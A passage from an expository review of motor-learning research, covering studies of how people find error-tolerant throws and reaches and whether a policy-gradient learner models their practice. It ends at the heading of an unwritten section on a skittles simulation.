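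- For the noise cost, it shrinks the cloud towards its mean in 100 steps and keeps the best step.
- For the covariation cost, it keeps the same 60 angles and 60 speeds but swaps speeds between throws whenever a swap lowers the average error, until no swap helps.

All three costs are measured in centimetres of error, but they do not add up to the total error. The rectangles from the previous section show why. With cutting errors of 0.1, the thin strip with sides (4, 0.25) has an expected loss of 0.161. Moving the aim to the best position would save 0.141, removing the scatter would save all 0.161, and pairing the errors as favourably as possible would save about 0.02. These savings total twice the loss because each remedy removes some of the same loss as another. If the average throw lies exactly on the manifold, the noise cost equals the whole error, and no other cost can exceed it.

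Cohen and Sternad followed twelve ordinary throwers for six days and three skilled ones for fifteen, at 180 throws a day. In the first block of 60 throws, tolerance was the largest cost for five of the twelve. By the sixth block, it was the smallest for eleven. In the last block, noise was the largest cost for ten, but this is almost inevitable once people aim at the right place.

Abe and Sternad found a similar order in thirteen people, whose average error fell from 9.2 to 3.0 centimetres over six days. The tolerance cost levelled off by the end of the first day and the covariation cost by about the end of the second, while the noise cost hardly changed. Levac and colleagues conclude from the skittles experiments that reducing random noise was not the main way people improved.

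Much of the early fall in the tolerance cost could come from beginners learning to hit the target, rather than from the drift towards forgiving solutions that the theory predicts. For example, a learner who aims for a rectangle with sides (4, 0.5), which has twice the right area, has a tolerance cost of about 1.14 when errors are 0.1. Correcting the area by moving to (4, 0.25) removes 1.00 of this, although the new rectangle is no more forgiving than the old one. Only the remaining 0.14 comes from moving along the manifold to the square. A sharp drop in the tolerance cost on the first day therefore doesn't show how far people have moved along the manifold.

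Another problem is that the result depends on the choice of coordinates. In *The Contribution of Covariation to Skill Improvement Is an Ambiguous Measure*, Smeets and Louw (2007) simulated a thrower who improves only by moving to more forgiving throws. With the noise unchanged, the average error fell from 0.52 metres in the first block to 0.20 in the second. The original method correctly attributed almost all the improvement to tolerance when they described each throw by its horizontal and vertical speed. When they described the same throws by direction and overall speed, tolerance appeared to reduce the error by 0.60 metres and covariation to increase it by 0.33.

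This objection also applies to the newer cost measures, because a cloud of points that keeps its shape when moved in one set of coordinates changes shape in another. The square lost its advantage over the strip in the same way when the errors were in the logarithms of the sides. To make a claim about tolerance, we therefore need a reason to think that people's errors are the same size everywhere in the chosen coordinates.

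In some redundant tasks, no solution is more tolerant of error than any other. *Search Strategies in the Perceptual-Motor Workspace* gives the example of a two-handed force task whose solutions form a straight line with equal tolerance everywhere. In *Effect of Feedback during Virtual Training of Grip Force Control*, people learned to control the grip of a simulated prosthetic hand. Their tolerance cost changed little, and most of their improvement came from lower noise. The targets differed only in horizontal position, which may have given people little reason to look for a more tolerant region.

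### Where throwers settled

Sternad and colleagues predicted which throw would be most tolerant of error, then checked where people ended up after practice. Nine graduate students took part in each of two experiments. Those in the first made 540 throws over three days, and those in the second made 900 over five. A ball that just touched the target had an error of 4 centimetres, and hitting the post counted as an error of 60 centimetres.

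Sternad and colleagues calculated the most tolerant throw in the same way as the smoothed reward, with error in place of reward. They set the noise to the throwers' typical scatter, which in the first experiment was about 12 degrees in angle and 40 degrees per second in speed. They compared the tolerance prediction with a second that also favoured slow throws, because fast movements are usually more variable and take more effort.

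In the first experiment, the most tolerant throw was at −44 degrees and 161 degrees per second. After the first day, people's throws clustered around −36 degrees and 136 degrees per second, and nobody used the fast throws that would also have hit the target. Sternad and colleagues drew an ellipse covering 95 per cent of each person's throws. The predicted throw lay inside the ellipses of seven of the nine people. An average ellipse covered about 30 per cent of the possible range of angles, so if people had chosen their angles at random, the chance of seven or more ellipses containing the predicted throw would have been 0.004.

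People chose this region even though it borders a part of the map where the ball hits the post. Some throwers stayed far from the border, while others aimed close to it and hit the post a fair number of times.

The result is good evidence that people preferred some throws to others, but not that they preferred tolerant ones. Adding the preference for slow throws put the predicted optimum at −29 degrees and 122 degrees per second, slightly closer to the centre of the cluster than the most tolerant throw was. A person who simply liked slow, easy throws could have ended up in the same place.

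The second experiment used a layout that separated the two predictions. Tolerance increased with speed up to 1,000 degrees per second, the top of the range considered, while a preference for slow throws predicted 142. People's average speeds fell between the two, ranging from 240 to 775 degrees per second. One person's ellipse came close to the tolerance peak, and another's enclosed the slow prediction.

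This counts against a strong preference for slow throws, but it is weak evidence that people prefer tolerant ones. Tolerance improved only slightly with speed, so even a learner that maximises its average score might be near where it started after 900 throws. People with no preference for tolerant throws would also have spread out.

The prediction also depends on people's movements being equally variable at all speeds. This held in the second experiment, where neither angle nor speed became more variable at higher speeds. But when six other people made the same movement without a target, both became much more variable as speed increased. Sternad and colleagues suggest that aiming at a target channels the variability along the solution manifold, which hides the increase.

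They also fitted both hypotheses to each person's throws, and the tolerance hypothesis fitted better for all eighteen people. For each person, they centred a five-by-five grid of squares on the person's average throw and measured how well each hypothesis predicted the distribution of throws over the squares. The comparison therefore tested the shape of the scatter around a location the person had already chosen, not whether that location was the most tolerant part of the map.

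Even as a test of shape, the comparison is weak. It used the Akaike information criterion,

$$\text{AIC} = 2k - 2\ln L ,$$

where $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $L$ is the likelihood of the data and a lower value is better. The hypothesis with the preference for slow throws has one more parameter, which adds 2 to its score. It fitted every person slightly better, but never by enough to make up for the 2 points. For one thrower in the first experiment, the log-likelihood improved from −3.05 to −3.00, and the AIC rose from 8.1 to 10.0.

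These log-likelihoods also look like averages per throw, because if all 25 squares were equally likely, one throw would have a log-likelihood of −3.22 and 360 throws would total about −1,160. If they are averages, then for all nine people the totals from the first experiment would favour the hypothesis that includes a preference for slow throws. Those totals would overstate the evidence, since one person's throws are not independent. The locations in the first experiment are therefore better evidence for tolerance than the model comparison is.

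### A longer window for letting go

In *Exploiting the geometry of the solution space*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018) looked at the whole swing as well as the moment of release. As the arm moves, its angle and speed trace a path across the map, and the release is one point on that path. The timing error is the interval between the actual release and the best possible release on that path. The timing window is how long the path stays within 1.1 centimetres of a perfect hit.

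A thrower can widen this window by shaping the swing so that its path follows the solution manifold instead of crossing it. A late release then changes both angle and speed, but the two changes offset each other and the ball still hits the target.

Zhang and colleagues assigned forty people to four target layouts, ten to each, and had them make 240 throws a day for six days. They named the layouts U, J, Box and I after the shapes of the solution manifolds on the map. The timing error fell significantly only from the first day to the second. It settled at 14 to 25 milliseconds, depending on the layout.

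In three of the layouts, the timing window grew over the six days. It went from 29 to 55 milliseconds in the Box layout and from 7 to 13 in the U layout. The size of the window helps explain how hard the tasks were. In the U layout, a typical release was off by 16 milliseconds, more than the width of the whole window, and people still hit the target less than 20 per cent of the time on the last day.

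The I layout was the control. Its manifold runs parallel to the speed axis, so only the angle matters. To follow it, the arm would have to change speed without changing its angle, which is physically impossible. The window in this layout did not grow. People still did well, with a hit rate above 60 per cent after the second day, because a wide range of angles hits this target.

The control also helps to rule out the possibility that the windows grew only because people slowed down. A slower arm takes longer to pass through any region of the map, so slowing down would have lengthened the window in the I layout as well. *Neuromotor Noise Is Malleable by Amplifying Perceived Errors* reports that release speed did not fall systematically with practice in another experiment with a similar throwing task.

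Zhang and colleagues then asked which of the two measures better predicted differences in error between people. The timing window was the better predictor in the J and U layouts once people had some practice, and in the Box layout on all six days. The timing error was the better predictor in the I layout. They also showed that both measures stay the same when the map uses different coordinates, so the measures avoid the problem Smeets and Louw raised.

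Of the three components, a longer window is partly covariation, since it makes errors in angle and speed cancel. But if the action is a swing plus a moment of release, a swing with a long window is noise-tolerant in the ordinary sense, because the usual mistiming changes the result less. The growth of the window over several days is clearer evidence that practice leads to tolerance than the first-day fall in the tolerance cost. This evidence concerns only mistimed releases. The experiment did not test whether these swings would also cope better with a heavier ball.

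The window may also explain why coaches often tell players to concentrate on the follow-through, although the arm can no longer affect the ball by then. An arm cannot change direction abruptly, so a swing that follows the manifold for some time before the release has to continue smoothly afterwards.

### Pointing next to a penalty

Skittles players have to discover the map for themselves, but other experiments show people where the rewards and penalties are and test whether they allow for their own errors when they aim. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* describes the original task of Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy. People had to touch a screen quickly. They earned a reward for touching inside a green circle and were penalised for touching inside a red circle that partly overlapped it.

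Without noise, every point inside the green circle and outside the red one is equally good. With noise, the best aim is away from the red circle, at a distance that depends on how much the person's touches scatter. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* found that people chose aims close to the best for their own variability, sometimes far from the centre of the green circle. *Compensation for Changing Motor Uncertainty* also found that people aimed away from the red circle, whether it was above, below, left or right of the green one.

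These results fit the idea that people account for their own noise, but they don't show that people know it precisely. Average winnings change slowly near the best aim point, so a person who misjudges the scatter of their touches can still earn almost the maximum.

People do worse when the payoffs are asymmetric. *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice* reports that, in a study by Wu and colleagues, the same people aimed well when the gains were symmetric and the best aim was inside the target, but poorly when the gains were asymmetric and the best aim was inside the penalty region. In that paper's own experiment, ten of fifteen people still aimed suboptimally after nine days of practice. In related tasks where a higher reward came with a greater risk of losing it, people tended to aim too close to the danger.

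In *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026) tested 120 people on a similar problem with eye movements. Looking at one half of a bar earned points, and looking at the other half lost them. Both gains and losses increased towards the middle, and the losses were twice as large. The spot that earned the most was therefore right next to the spot that lost the most, and the safest margin depended on how accurately a person could direct their gaze.

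In the second half of the experiment, Wolf and colleagues added random errors to the feedback, so that people seemed less accurate. The best aim moved away from the middle by 0.24 to 0.28 degrees of visual angle, but people shifted their aim by only 0.09 degrees on average. The instructions may have contributed to this small shift, because they said a different algorithm was now calculating where people had looked, which gave people a reason to blame the equipment.

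After each eye movement, some people saw where their gaze had landed, and others saw only the points they had won or lost. Those who saw the points scored higher. This suggests that a score can guide people towards a good aim at least as well as a view of the error, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The bar had no mark in the middle, so people who saw only that their gaze had landed close to the middle had to guess whether they had won or lost points. Even with accurate feedback, the people who saw their points landed 47 per cent of their eye movements too close to the penalty and 23 per cent too far from it.

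Wolf and colleagues also explained the payoffs beforehand, so people could work out a sensible aim without discovering it from rewards. Experiments in which people point next to a visible penalty circle have the same limitation.

### What the skittles players saw and were told

Skittles players had more than a score to learn from, although they did not know the map in advance. Sternad and colleagues showed the ball's path for a second after each release. Cohen and Sternad added an enlarged view of the path near the target, and the target changed colour when the ball passed within 1.2 centimetres of its centre. Zhang and colleagues showed players the ball's flight and a colour change for a hit. Players in all three studies could see on which side the ball had missed and by how much.

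Correcting each miss would not by itself have led participants to forgiving throws, but people who watch the ball can also see how widely their misses scatter and compare one way of throwing with another. They can learn more from this than from a count of hits, particularly in the U layout, where more than four in five throws missed.

The instructions in the 2011 experiments by Sternad and colleagues also in effect asked for the behaviour the experimenters were looking for. On the first day, the experimenters told people to try different angles and speeds until they found a strategy that gave reliable results, and a reliable strategy is very nearly a tolerant one. From the second day on, people were to stop exploring and keep the strategy that had worked best. In the first experiment, people made most of their improvement on the first day. The analysis of their chosen throws leaves that day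 out, so it shows where people settled but not how they got there.

Cohen and Sternad helped people more directly by showing them roughly where to release the ball and not letting them try other ways of throwing. This may account for part of the rapid fall in the tolerance cost. Zhang and colleagues told people only to hit the centre of the target without touching the post, so their instructions are less likely to explain the growing timing window. But their players also saw the ball's path on every throw. Practice led them to more tolerant throws. Testing whether a score alone would have been enough would require experiments that hide the ball's path and report only success or failure.

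## Can people find those solutions from the score alone?

Manley and colleagues used a reaching task with a very simple solution manifold to test whether people move towards better solutions that nobody has pointed out to them.

### A hidden slope along an arc

Participants held the handle of a robotic arm, under a mirror that hid their hand. They reached from a starting point towards a 90-degree arc 12 centimetres away. They had to reach the right distance but could hit the arc at any point, so the solution manifold consisted of all the directions at that distance. At the end of each reach, an arc-shaped cursor showed how far the hand had gone but not in which direction. A hit earned a penny and made the target explode on the screen.

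Direction secretly mattered too. Across a window ten degrees wide, the chance of a hit rose from 0.2 at one edge to 0.8 at the other. Manley and colleagues created this slope in three ways:

- They changed the width of the reward zone, which is the range of distances that counted as a hit. The target on the screen stayed the same.
- They magnified people's own errors in distance by a factor between 1.17 and 5.29. Where the factor was 1.5, a person who overshot by one centimetre saw the cursor 1.5 centimetres past the target.
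- They added random noise to the distance that the cursor showed. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 centimetres.

The chance of a hit changed by about the same amount in all three versions, but people saw the cursor behave differently in each. With a narrower reward zone, the cursor was as steady as before, but people received less reward. With magnified errors, the cursor scattered more widely but still followed the hand. With random noise, it scattered just as widely and no longer followed the hand closely.

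Each block had 80 reaches, and everyone did each version twice, once with the better side on the left and once with it on the right. Manley and colleagues averaged the direction of the last 40 reaches in each block and measured learning as half the angle between the two averages.

The window followed each person's recent average direction until it was 25 degrees from the centre. As a result, everyone encountered the slope, but moving in the better direction brought little lasting reward. After shifting by ten degrees, a person was back in the middle of the window, with about an even chance of a hit.

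### Knowing what to vary

Eighteen people started without knowing that direction mattered, and in interviews afterwards thirteen of them still did not know. When asked which side had been better in the last block, seven of the thirteen guessed correctly, about as many as expected by chance. These thirteen shifted their reaches towards the better side by an average of 0.45 degrees, compared with 8.2 degrees for the five who had noticed that direction mattered.

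Noticing might be a result of learning well rather than a cause, so Manley and colleagues told five more people in advance that some directions might be easier than others. This group shifted by 13.8 degrees. The groups are small, but the large difference from the unaware people is good evidence that knowing what to vary helps people learn.

The ten people who knew about direction learned equally well in all three versions, including the one with a changing reward zone, where only the score indicated that one direction was better than another. A scalar reward can therefore move people along a solution manifold within 80 reaches, provided they know which quantity to vary.

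The thirteen unaware people learned nothing from the reward zone or from magnified errors. They shifted significantly only when the computer added random noise, and even then much less than the aware people did.

Part of the difference is that aware people varied their direction more. But the unaware people's reaches also covered the whole window, and a gap between the groups remained after Manley and colleagues adjusted for the amount of variation. The adjustment assumed a straight-line relation between exploration and learning, which may be wrong. In the interviews, unaware people said they had paid attention to their speed, arm posture and grip. They may have tried the better direction many times and attributed the results to something else.

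"Aware" here means that a person could say that direction mattered when an experimenter asked at the end. *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning* notes that researchers use "explicit" and "implicit" in several ways. In sports psychology, for example, implicit learning often means learning that needs little attention. The paper also notes that what people can report about a movement may change as they practise. An interview at the end could miss a hunch that someone acted on early and then dropped.

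### People's own errors and random noise

Of the three versions, the one with magnified errors most closely resembles a brittle region of a solution manifold. Manley and colleagues in effect made $\lambda$, the factor by which slips grow in the throwing model, depend on the direction of the reach. A person with ordinary hands would therefore miss more often on one side of the arc, though someone with steady hands would do equally well anywhere on it. Maximising the average score should then favour the noise-tolerant side, but the unaware people showed no sign of moving there.

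Random noise is different because it acts like a gusty wind that blows harder in some directions, and people couldn't remove it by improving their own movements. So the only learning that occurred without awareness was a move away from a disturbance outside the body. This doesn't show that people move towards solutions that tolerate their own execution noise.

Magnified error and random noise may be harder to tell apart in ordinary throwing. People can feel roughly how far they have reached, so they can notice that a magnified error depends on where their hand went. But a thrower who releases the ball a few milliseconds late may feel nothing unusual. An unforgiving throw would then seem to produce random misses, and the response to random noise that Manley and colleagues found might help the thrower avoid that throw. Their experiment did not test this conjecture.

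A second experiment tested whether the look of the noise could guide people when the reward did not differ. Every person took part in three conditions. The first repeated the random noise. The second also used random noise, but the reward zone widened with it, so the chance of a hit was the same everywhere. In the third, the noise changed gradually from magnified errors on one side to random noise on the other, while the total scatter and the chance of a hit stayed constant. The 21 people who remained unaware shifted towards the better side in the first condition, as before, but showed no significant learning in the other two.

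The evidence for learning from random noise is modest. One-tailed tests, which check only for a shift in the expected direction, gave p-values of 0.023 in the first experiment and 0.030 in the second. Two-tailed tests would give about 0.046 and 0.060. The result is more convincing because it appeared in two separate groups of people and because the three conditions in the first experiment also differed significantly from one another.

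Unaware people in the two experiments learned only when a difference in success, more scatter and a weaker link between movement and result all pointed the same way. They may need all three signals, but Manley and colleagues suggest that each may be too weak on its own to produce measurable learning in a short block. They recommend much longer training with each signal alone.

They also suggest why a learner might care about scatter for its own sake. A steadier solution will still work if the target later shrinks, and a controllable one lets a person adapt quickly if the goal or the dynamics change. These would be forms of robustness to a changed task, in addition to tolerance of everyday slips. But the experiment doesn't directly support such a preference, because people didn't move towards the steadier side when it scored no higher.

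### The redundancy of the arm

The many postures of the arm form a more natural manifold than an arc that people can hit in any direction. Mehler, Reichenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Minimizing endpoint variability through reinforcement learning during reaching movements*, tested whether people would change their arm posture to avoid random noise.

Participants moved a hidden fingertip 15 centimetres to a target. The movement was flat, so three joints (shoulder, elbow and wrist) controlled a position with two coordinates, and the angle of the wrist determined the rest of the posture once the fingertip was on target. The computer then displaced the cursor at the end of the reach by a random amount that depended on the wrist. If $\Delta$ is the change in wrist angle in the favoured direction, in degrees from the person's usual angle, the standard deviation of the noise in centimetres was

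$$\text{SD} = 2 - 0.4\,\Delta \qquad \text{for } -5 \le \Delta \le 5 .$$

One group could reduce the noise by extending the wrist and the other by flexing it. Moving five degrees in the favoured direction removed the noise completely, moving five degrees the other way doubled it, and moving further either way had no additional effect. Unlike the window in the earlier study, this relationship between wrist angle and noise stayed fixed, so people who changed their posture kept the benefit.

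Mehler and colleagues excluded the five people who had worked out that the wrist mattered, leaving nine in the extension group and eleven in the flexion group. Over eight blocks of practice, both groups reduced the cursor's average displacement by about one centimetre and earned more points. But only the extension group changed its posture as predicted, and the change was clear only in the last two blocks. The flexion group's average wrist angle was about the same at the end as at the start.

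The flexion group reduced the noise without flexing, which seems odd. One possible reason is that the comparison begins with the first block of noise. People in both groups tended to extend their wrists when the noise began, which increased the noise for the flexion group. Part of that group's later improvement may have come from reversing this extension. The limit on the noise may also have contributed. If four people flex by five degrees and a fifth extends by twenty, the average posture is unchanged, but the average standard deviation falls from 2 centimetres to 0.8.

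Mehler and colleagues also tested whether people drift towards an extended wrist with practice. Nine people who saw accurate feedback did not, and neither did five who saw the same amount of noise in every posture. They suggest, as an after-the-fact explanation, that flexing further takes more effort, so people mostly explored in the other direction. If they are right, the effort of exploring can keep people away from a steadier solution, even one only five degrees away.

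These results also come from one-tailed tests. The p-values were 0.019 and 0.024 for the reduction in noise, and 0.004 and 0.007 for the extension group's posture in the last two blocks. All four would stay below 0.05 if doubled, but the groups are small and the flexion group did not confirm the main prediction.

The study supports the idea that people can change their posture over hundreds of reaches, without knowing it, to escape random noise. It is less informative about learning from a scalar reward, because people saw the displaced cursor as well as their points. Mehler and colleagues think the visible error was the more likely cause of the learning. As in the earlier study, the noise came from a computer, not from the person's own arm.

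### Working out what the score depends on

If the main obstacle is credit assignment, people should do well when only a few quantities matter and they can vary each one deliberately. In *Credit Assignment during Movement Reinforcement Learning*, Dam, Kording and Wei (2013) gave sixteen people such a task. Participants drew a line with a stylus, trying to match an invisible target path. The paths varied in direction and curvature. After each attempt, participants saw a single payment of up to 50 cents. They had 25 attempts at each of 50 paths.

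For half of the participants, the payment weighted errors in direction at 0.8 and errors in curvature at 0.2. For the other half, the weights were reversed. People corrected the more heavily weighted property faster. When direction had the larger weight, the error in direction shrank with a time constant of 3.3 attempts, compared with 8.1 for curvature. With the weights reversed, the time constants were 11.8 for direction and 3.7 for curvature. The best payment for each path averaged 45.6 cents, so people could find a nearly perfect path from a single number and work on the right property first.

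Dam and colleagues did not test whether people prefer noise-tolerant paths, and their payment scheme gave people little reason to prefer them. Participants kept the highest payment from the 25 attempts at each path, so one lucky hit was worth as much as 25 reliable ones. The argument for noise tolerance depends on a learner trying to raise its average reward.

People also left some errors uncorrected when they barely lowered the score. In the group for which curvature mattered more, the error in direction levelled off at 0.48, on a scale where values usually lie between 0 and 1, while the group for which direction mattered more reduced it to 0.23. People may likewise fail to correct for a difference in tolerance that only slightly changes the average score.

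A hit-or-miss score makes the problem harder. In *Learning a reach trajectory based on binary reward feedback* (2021), van der Kooij, van Mastrigt and colleagues had people copy a slanted line in virtual reality with a hand they couldn't see. The computer rewarded attempts that were accurate enough in slant, length or both. People's combined error fell, but the Bayes factor was only 1.38, meaning the data were 1.38 times as likely if people learned as if they did not. With a curved line, where more features of the movement affected the reward, the Bayes factor was 0.6 and the errors did not fall significantly.

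Van der Kooij and colleagues' results make the role of awareness less clear. They did not tell one extra group which features counted. That group's combined error did not fall significantly, but its learning did not differ significantly from the informed group's either. Because both groups learned so little, the comparison could easily miss a real effect of awareness. The researchers also found that giving feedback on one feature at a time did not help, although it should have made credit assignment easier.

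Two brain-imaging studies add indirect evidence. In *Reconfigurations of cortical manifold structure during reward-based motor learning*, 36 people learned over 200 trials, from a score alone, to reshape a path they traced with a finger they couldn't see. *Distinct patterns of connectivity with the motor cortex reflect different components* compared a similar task with one in which people adapted to a rotated cursor. People who showed more of the brain connectivity pattern linked to deliberate strategies in the cursor task also learned more from the score. This fits the view that reward-based learning relies partly on conscious reasoning, but a correlation across people can't show that the reasoning caused the learning.

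With instructions, a learner can skip some of this reasoning. *Age-dependent predictors of effective reinforcement motor learning across childhood* describes a game in which players steer a cartoon penguin across a strip of ice and see only whether it slips. The experimenters told players that the penguin would never slip at one particular place, so they knew from the start that position was what mattered, as the aware people in the arc experiment did. Adults and older children found that place within 100 attempts, while children aged three to eight on average did not.

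### Wandering along the manifold

A learner has to try different solutions to compare them, and reward seems to keep people moving along the manifold of solutions. In *Reinforcement-based processes actively regulate motor exploration along redundant solution manifolds*, Roth, Calalo and colleagues (2023) studied this in three reaching experiments. They varied the size of the visible target, the size of a hidden reward zone and how often a successful reach earned a reward.

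People's reaches wandered along the manifold in a random walk, with each reach differing slightly from the last and the small changes adding up. Earlier theories explained this wandering as a passive result of uncorrected noise. Roth and colleagues conclude that people drive it by moving their aim towards recently rewarded actions.

A later study, *Roles and interplay of reinforcement-based and error-based processes during reaching and gait*, compared kinds of feedback. People reached for a long rectangle and could stop anywhere along its length. The study measured wandering by the correlation between each stopping point and the next, which is low if people keep correcting back towards one place. The correlation was highest when 36 young adults received only rewards, lowest when they saw only their final hand position, and in between when they received both. Ten people with Parkinson's disease,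 which damages brain circuits involved in learning from reward, explored less than a comparison group of twelve people of similar age.

If seeing the error suppresses movement along the manifold, then the skittles players and the people in the arm-posture study, who could see their errors, may have explored less than they would have with a score alone.

Exploration alone does not select among solutions. Every part of the long rectangle counted equally, so following recent successes led in no consistent direction. If some solutions on a manifold tolerated more noise, successes would be more frequent around them, and the same rule would produce a drift towards them. That drift may be slow compared with the wandering, as it was for the language model that Hoy and colleagues trained with evolution strategies.

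In *Reward-based learning of a redundant task*, Tamagnone, Casadio and Sanguineti (2013) asked people to move between two visible points and gave them only a score, which depended on how close their path came to a third, hidden point. Infinitely many paths earn the maximum score. People did not converge on a common path, and the one each person settled on depended on what that person had happened to try earlier.

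This resembles the rectangle learner that stops at whichever solution it has reached when the noise fades. But it is weak evidence against a preference for noise-tolerant solutions, because people had no reason to leave the first good path they found unless some paths made it easier to pass close to the hidden point every time.

People did become less variable with practice, and the steadiest part of their path gradually moved towards the hidden point. They reduced their noise most where it affected the score, which raises their average score even without movement along the manifold.

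### Too weak a signal or too little practice?

The unaware people in the arc experiment may have failed because a scalar reward is too weak a signal when people don't know what to vary, or because 80 reaches were too few. The reaching model of Therrien and colleagues shows roughly how much learning to expect. In that model, the aim moves on average by the variance of the exploration times the slope of the success rate. In the arc experiment, the chance of a hit rose by 0.6 over ten degrees, a slope of 0.06 per degree, and the moving window kept the slope at that value.

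Suppose a person explores direction with a standard deviation of one degree. By the middle of the last 40 reaches, after about 60 updates, the expected shift is

$$1^2 \times 0.06 \times 60 = 3.6 \text{ degrees}.$$

If people explore only after a failure, as Hill and colleagues assume, the figure is about half as large. The unaware people shifted by only 0.45 degrees. The model matches that shift only if exploration has a standard deviation of about 0.35 degrees, far less than the variation in their actual reaches. They must not have learned from most of that variation, either because they didn't sense it or because they didn't connect it with the reward.

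The two readings also overlap, because a learner that gives direction so little credit still moves. At 0.45 degrees per 60 reaches, it would take about 1,300 reaches to shift by ten degrees. The skittles players in Zhang and colleagues' six-day study made 1,440 throws. Such slow learning could therefore go unnoticed in a block of 80 reaches and still matter over a week of practice. The estimate is very uncertain, because the standard error of the shift was 0.47 degrees and the average includes the blocks with random noise. For magnified errors alone, the data are compatible with no learning.

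A longer experiment shows that people can learn from hits and misses without noticing it. In *Implicit reward-based motor learning*, van Mastrigt, Tsay and colleagues (2023) had people reach towards a target 700 times without seeing their hand. A pleasant sound marked a hit and a buzz marked a miss. For one group of twenty, the hidden reward zone moved by 1.5 degrees every 100 reaches until it was 7.5 degrees from where it had started. All twenty followed it, and by the end their reaches had shifted by a median of 7.1 degrees.

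Sixty per cent of this group wrongly thought the feedback had been accurate throughout. Half said they had aimed straight at the target, a quarter said they had aimed towards the new zone, and a quarter said they had aimed away from it. When van Mastrigt and colleagues switched off the feedback and asked people to reach straight for the target, a median shift of 3.4 degrees remained.

These people didn't know that their aim had changed, but they knew that direction determined whether they scored a hit. The unaware people in the arc experiment didn't know that direction mattered. The longer study therefore shows that people can learn without noticing it, but it doesn't show whether they can find the relevant quantity among many without help.

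It also suggests a limit on unnoticed learning. In a second group, the reward zone moved by 25 degrees, and most people realised that something was wrong and deliberately changed their aim. After the feedback stopped, a median shift of 2.2 degrees remained, no larger than in the first group. If learning without awareness stops after a few degrees, people will not move far along a manifold with more practice unless they also start choosing deliberately. Results in the second group varied widely, so the limit is uncertain.

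*Isolating error-based and reward-based learning in a real-world task via gradual perturbations* (2026) also used slowly growing changes, in a virtual reality pool game. People reached the same final correction with either kind of feedback, but how often they succeeded and how much their shots varied along the way depended on which kind they got. Here, too, the players knew they had to get the direction of the shot right.

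People can also learn to prefer a less noisy part of a task when they can see their options. In *Interaction between decision-making and motor learning when selecting reach targets*, Zhu, Gallivan and colleagues (2023) let people choose one of three targets on each of 400 trials. The computer rotated the cursor by a random amount at the end of the movement. The rotation was smallest in one hidden direction and grew with the target's distance from it. People who faced only this random noise soon learned to choose targets near the least noisy direction. They saw where the cursor landed, so they knew the size and direction of each miss as well as its penalty.

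Other groups faced the same noise plus a constant rotation of 10 to 40 degrees, which they had to learn to compensate for. The larger the constant rotation, the worse people were at finding the quietest direction. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the compensation being mostly local, so people who practise in one direction become accurate there but not elsewhere. When they try a target in a quieter direction, they do worse at first and go back to the practised one.

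A model in which people choose the target with the smallest total error fitted these choices better than one in which they choose the target with the least noise. In a second experiment, people first practised without noise against a 40-degree rotation in all directions. The 19 of 36 who learned to compensate for it were then better at finding the less noisy targets than people without the training. Part of this advantage may come from selecting the better learners, and the test was again one-tailed (p = 0.029).

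This complicates the case for longer practice. More attempts give a slow learner time to drift towards a noise-tolerant solution, but they also make its current solution more accurate, so trying another lowers the score more at first. A learner can then stay in a noisy region while its score keeps improving.

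## Does a policy-gradient learner improve the way people do?

The skittles players could see where the ball went, so their progress cannot show what they would have learned from a score alone. A computer model can be limited to the score. In *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, Haith (2026) simulated a policy-gradient learner on three tasks that people had already practised in the laboratory and compared its performance with theirs. He proposes the model as an account of how people refine a skill over hundreds or thousands of attempts. Older models explain how people quickly correct a familiar movement when something disturbs it, but those models predict only shifts in the average movement and don't explain why movements become less variable.

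### The learning rule

The model draws each action $a$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It then compares the reward $r$ with $\bar r$, a running average of recent rewards. The difference $\delta = r-\bar r$ is the reward prediction error. The mean moves by

$$\Delta\mu = \alpha\,\delta\,\Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. A throw that does better than usual pulls the aim towards itself, and one that does worse pushes the aim away.

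This is the REINFORCE rule, which Williams (1992), in *Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning*, derived for a broad class of random policies. It also applies to the noise. For throws with an angle and a speed, the noise forms an ellipse on the map. Haith describes the ellipse by the variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ along its two axes and by the angle $\phi$ at which it lies. If $v_k=\ln\lambda_k$, and $z_k$ is the deviation along axis $k$ in standard deviations, the size of the noise changes by

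$$\Delta v_k = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\delta\,(z_k^2-1).$$

The logarithm keeps the variance positive. A good throw widens the noise along an axis if it lands more than one standard deviation from the aim on that axis, and narrows the noise if it lands closer. Bad throws have the opposite effects.

The orientation has its own update. With $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the deviations along the two axes,

$$\Delta\phi = \alpha\,\delta\,u_1u_2\left(\frac{1}{\lambda_2}-\frac{1}{\lambda_1}\right).$$

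A good throw to one side of the ellipse's long axis rotates that axis towards the throw. If the ellipse is a circle, the bracket is zero, because rotating a circle doesn't change it.

When the aim is at a local maximum of reward, this rule shrinks the noise. Williams explains that about two thirds of the samples fall within one standard deviation of the mean, and these tend to be the better ones. If the reward is flat around the maximum, the noise shrinks only until bad results become very rare. A learner can therefore keep more of its variability when its solution tolerates larger errors. Williams also found that if rewards are never negative and the learner doesn't subtract the running average, the noise can vanish before the aim reaches a local maximum.

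### Two throws in numbers

This example uses Haith's learning rate for skittles, $\alpha=0.07$, and measures angle and speed in units of their starting spread, as his model does. In these units, the aim is at (0, 0) and both variances are 1. The reward is minus the distance by which the ball misses the target. We assume that recent throws have missed by 0.50 metres on average.

The first throw deviates by +1.5 in angle and −0.5 in speed and misses by only 0.20 metres. The prediction error is $-0.20-(-0.50)=+0.30$, so the aim moves by

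$$0.07\times0.30\times(1.5,\,-0.5) = (0.032,\,-0.011).$$

The throw's angle was far from the aim, so the spread in angle grows by about 0.7 per cent. Its speed was close to the aim, so the spread in speed shrinks by about 0.4 per cent. The running average gives the newest throw a weight of 5 per cent, so the expected miss falls to 0.485 metres.

Suppose instead that, from the same starting point, the learner had made a worse throw, with deviations of +0.4 in angle and +0.2 in speed and a miss of 0.80 metres. The prediction error is −0.30, so the aim moves away from the throw, by −0.008 in angle and −0.004 in speed. A bad result so close to the aim suggests that the aim is poor, and both spreads grow, by 0.4 and 0.5 per cent. The aim moves away only because the throw was worse than the recent average. If the average miss had been a metre, the aim would have moved towards the same throw.

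### The skittles simulation

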